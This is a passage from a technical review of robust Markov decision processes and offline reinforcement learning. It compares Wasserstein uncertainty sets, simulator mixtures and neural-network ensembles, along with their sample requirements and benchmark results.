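In *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, Ramani (2026) assumes that the next state is s′ = F(s,a,ξ), where F is a known function and ξ is a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent draws from an unknown distribution that is the same for all states and actions.

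Suppose a shop's stock tomorrow is today's stock plus the delivery minus demand. If customers wanted 30 units one day, the shopkeeper can work out what would have happened with any other stock and order. N days of records therefore give N samples for every state-action pair, including those that never occurred. But the records must show demand, not just sales, because sales can't exceed the stock and so understate demand on busy days. The rate now depends on the dimension of the disturbance, here demand, which may be much lower than that of the state.

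The uncertainty set contains all disturbance distributions within a chosen distance θ of the empirical one. The worst-case distribution can still differ between states, as with the energy trader's shared price movements, so the robust value remains somewhat pessimistic.

Ramani derives the guarantees from general conditions on the distance, without committing to a particular one. If the continuity and compactness conditions on the system hold, there are two main results:

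- Suppose that distributions close in the chosen distance also give close averages for every bounded function with limited slope. If the radius shrinks to zero as N grows, then with probability 1 both the robust value and the robust policy's true value converge to the optimal value, from every starting state.
- If the radius gives containment with probability at least 1−δ, the robust value is a valid bound on the robust policy's true value from all starting states at once, with the same probability. (Ramani minimises costs, so the paper's upper bound on cost is a lower bound on value here.)

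Seven distances meet the first condition: total variation, Hellinger, KL, χ², Wasserstein, bounded Lipschitz and Prokhorov. The second condition is harder to meet. When there are finitely many possible disturbances, Ramani gives a radius for total variation and Hellinger, but only an approximate one for KL and χ². With continuous disturbances, only the Wasserstein, bounded Lipschitz and Prokhorov metrics can be used, and Ramani derives the radii for the last two from the Wasserstein radius.

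To reach a target gap, the planner has to choose N and θ together. Let L_F be the largest slope of F, with γL_F below 1, and let m be the dimension of the disturbance. With a Wasserstein ball and rewards in [0,1], the gap is at most 2θΔ, where

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{L_r}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_F)}$$

For m of at least 3 and sufficiently thin tails, a radius achieves gap ε with probability at least 1−δ if

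$$\left(\frac{\log(2c_1/\delta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/m}\le\;\theta\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2\Delta}$$

The lower limit ensures containment and the upper limit ensures accuracy. With too little data no radius satisfies both. The planner needs enough samples to bring the lower limit down to the upper one:

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2c_1/\delta)}{c_2}\left(\frac{2\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^m$$

With γ = 0.9, L_r = L_F = 1 and a target gap of 1, Δ is 200, so the radius can be at most 0.0025. For a three-dimensional disturbance, N is then 64 million times the factor in front. At γ = 0.99, the same relative gap takes 1,000 times as many samples, compared with 121 times as many in the finite case. The factor in front depends on c₁ and c₂, which depend on the tails of the unknown distribution, so a planner who can't bound those tails some other way can't compute the radius.

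Part of this requirement comes from treating all the distances alike. For Wasserstein distance, the slope argument in the previous subsection makes the first term of Δ unnecessary. In the example, this halves Δ and cuts the data requirement by a factor of 8; with L_F = 0.5, the factor would be about 275. The exponent m remains because it comes from requiring containment. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) uses the same kind of set, with an empirical disturbance distribution and a radius chosen for containment, so it has the same exponent.

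Ramani also shows that the nominal value, unlike the robust value, can be an unreliable upper limit on a policy's true cost. In a small constructed example, the nominal policy's true cost stays within its computed cost with probability exactly 50% for every odd sample size, and at most 75% for any sample size. More data can therefore make the nominal policy nearly optimal without making its computed cost a reliable limit.

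If the disturbances follow a different distribution after deployment, Ramani's bound adds a term for the difference and also multiplies the whole bound by 1/(1−γ). The planner can avoid this extra factor by adding the largest plausible shift η to the radius θ, which works for Wasserstein balls as it did for L1 balls. The gap after deployment is then at most 2(θ+η)Δ.

### Sets built from a few simulators

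Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, start from K models that the planner can simulate, which they call generating kernels. An inventory planner might use one model each for low, normal and peak demand. In each state, the uncertainty set contains weighted averages of the K next-state distributions, with the same weights for all actions. The set is therefore rectangular across states but not across actions.

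Their algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it estimates the current policy's robust value by letting an opponent repeatedly adjust the weights in response to simulated transitions. Then it improves the policy by solving a small game between the planner and the opponent in each state it encounters. With high probability, the resulting policy's average robust value is within ε of the optimum after on the order of 1/ε² simulated transitions, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this power of ε, because ordinary MDPs, the special case in which all K models are the same, already require it.

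The dimension no longer appears in the exponent because the algorithm estimates only averages rather than a whole distribution, and the error of an average falls like 1/√n in any dimension. But the samples come from simulators, not the real system. The planner supplies the K models and the allowed weights, so more simulation neither shrinks the uncertainty set nor tests whether it contains the true model. As with a fixed radius, ε is a shortfall in robust value, not a suboptimality gap.

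Containment can fail even when the real system seems to lie between the models. Suppose two models use Poisson distributions, a standard choice for counts, with average demands of 10 and 20 per day, while real demand is Poisson with an average of 15. A mixture of the two models has two peaks, one near each average, and no mixture matches the real distribution. Adding more models reduces the mismatch. For a continuous range of conditions, such as all possible winds acting on a drone, Li and colleagues suggest drawing K conditions at random from a nominal distribution. The resulting error is of order 1/√K times a polynomial in the number of wind parameters.

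The 1/ε² rate also stops at a floor. The algorithm represents value functions as weighted sums of chosen features, and the theorem covers only targets of at least

$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{128\,D^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$$

where ε_approx is the largest error in approximating any of the relevant value functions this way, and D is a mismatch between state distributions that is never below 1. Even with D = 1 and γ = 0.9, a target of 1 needs features accurate to within 0.000008. The constant is probably loose, but the difficulty of a high-dimensional state hasn't disappeared. It has become the problem of finding good features.

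Li and colleagues defend their construction partly by arguing that it is hard to choose a radius for a changed system. A planner who knows that average demand may rise by 1 still doesn't know which KL radius to use, because the KL divergence is 0.005 if the average rises from 100 to 101 but 1.6 if it rises from 0.1 to 1.1. This is a good argument against KL, but it doesn't apply to Wasserstein distance, which is 1 in both cases. Li and colleagues leave algorithms for Wasserstein sets as an open problem.

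### Ensembles of neural networks

When F is unknown and no simulator exists, researchers usually train neural networks to predict the next state. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical choice as an ensemble of networks trained on the same dataset, each predicting a Gaussian distribution for the next state. Because the networks interpolate between similar inputs, data from one state informs predictions for similar states, even without a known F.

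*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ensemble as the uncertainty set. For each state-action pair, the method computes the next-step value with every network and keeps the lowest. This value is close to the nominal one where data are plentiful, because the networks give similar values, and much more pessimistic where data are scarce, because their values tend to differ. The method also penalises large changes from the previous policy to keep training stable.

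Lin and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark, covering three simulated robots and six kinds of data, from random movements to expert control. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the method averaged 89.1. The closest competitor, PMDB, which targets a percentile over models rather than the worst model, averaged 88.2. Lin and colleagues' method did better on 11 of the 18 datasets, but its lead in the average comes entirely from the walking robot's "medium-replay" data, where it scored 96.4 to PMDB's 79.9. Without that dataset, both methods average 88.6. Most competitors' scores also come from their original papers, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better.

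Their ablation, which replaced the worst network with a randomly chosen one, is more informative. Scores fell on all 18 datasets, typically by about 10%, and varied more between runs. Taking the worst case clearly helps this method, but it doesn't guarantee a good score. RAMBO, another method that optimises against an adversarial model, averaged only 68.0 in Lin and colleagues' table.

None of this gives the ensemble a radius. Lin and colleagues prove that their update is a γ-contraction and that, with exact optimisation, each round's policy has at least as high a robust value as the last. Both theorems take the uncertainty set as given, so they don't show that the ensemble contains the true model or how quickly it converges to that model as data grow.

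Containment is doubtful because the networks share their data and architecture, so they can all make the same wrong prediction. A Gaussian also can't describe a machine that either keeps running or breaks down. The number of networks implicitly sets the radius as well. If their values were independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of five would average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean and the lowest of 100 would average 2.5, even with the same data.

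An ensemble of seven networks would be too small even if the networks were independent draws from a correct posterior, for the same reason that 20 posterior draws were too few earlier. The true value at any one state-action pair would lie below all seven networks' values one time in eight. A policy passes through many such pairs, and although the errors may partly cancel, the planner has no bound that holds at every pair.

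Ni and colleagues show that many methods without an explicit uncertainty set also fit the robust framework. Some discourage actions that are absent from the data, which is equivalent to using a set in which every unseen state-action pair can yield the lowest possible reward. Finding such a set explains why a method is cautious, but it doesn't provide a confidence level. In a continuous space nearly every pair is unseen, so applying that set literally would rule out almost every action, and the method's results depend on how the network generalises.

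*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) gives a proposition that requires a set covering every next state the target system could produce. Its algorithm instead uses the ensemble's predictions, which the paper acknowledges can't provide that coverage, so overestimated values may remain. A second result assumes that the learned model's prediction error stays small, which the paper describes as difficult to achieve with limited data. Held-out transitions can be used to measure that error for the states and actions the old policy visited, but the robust policy may visit others.
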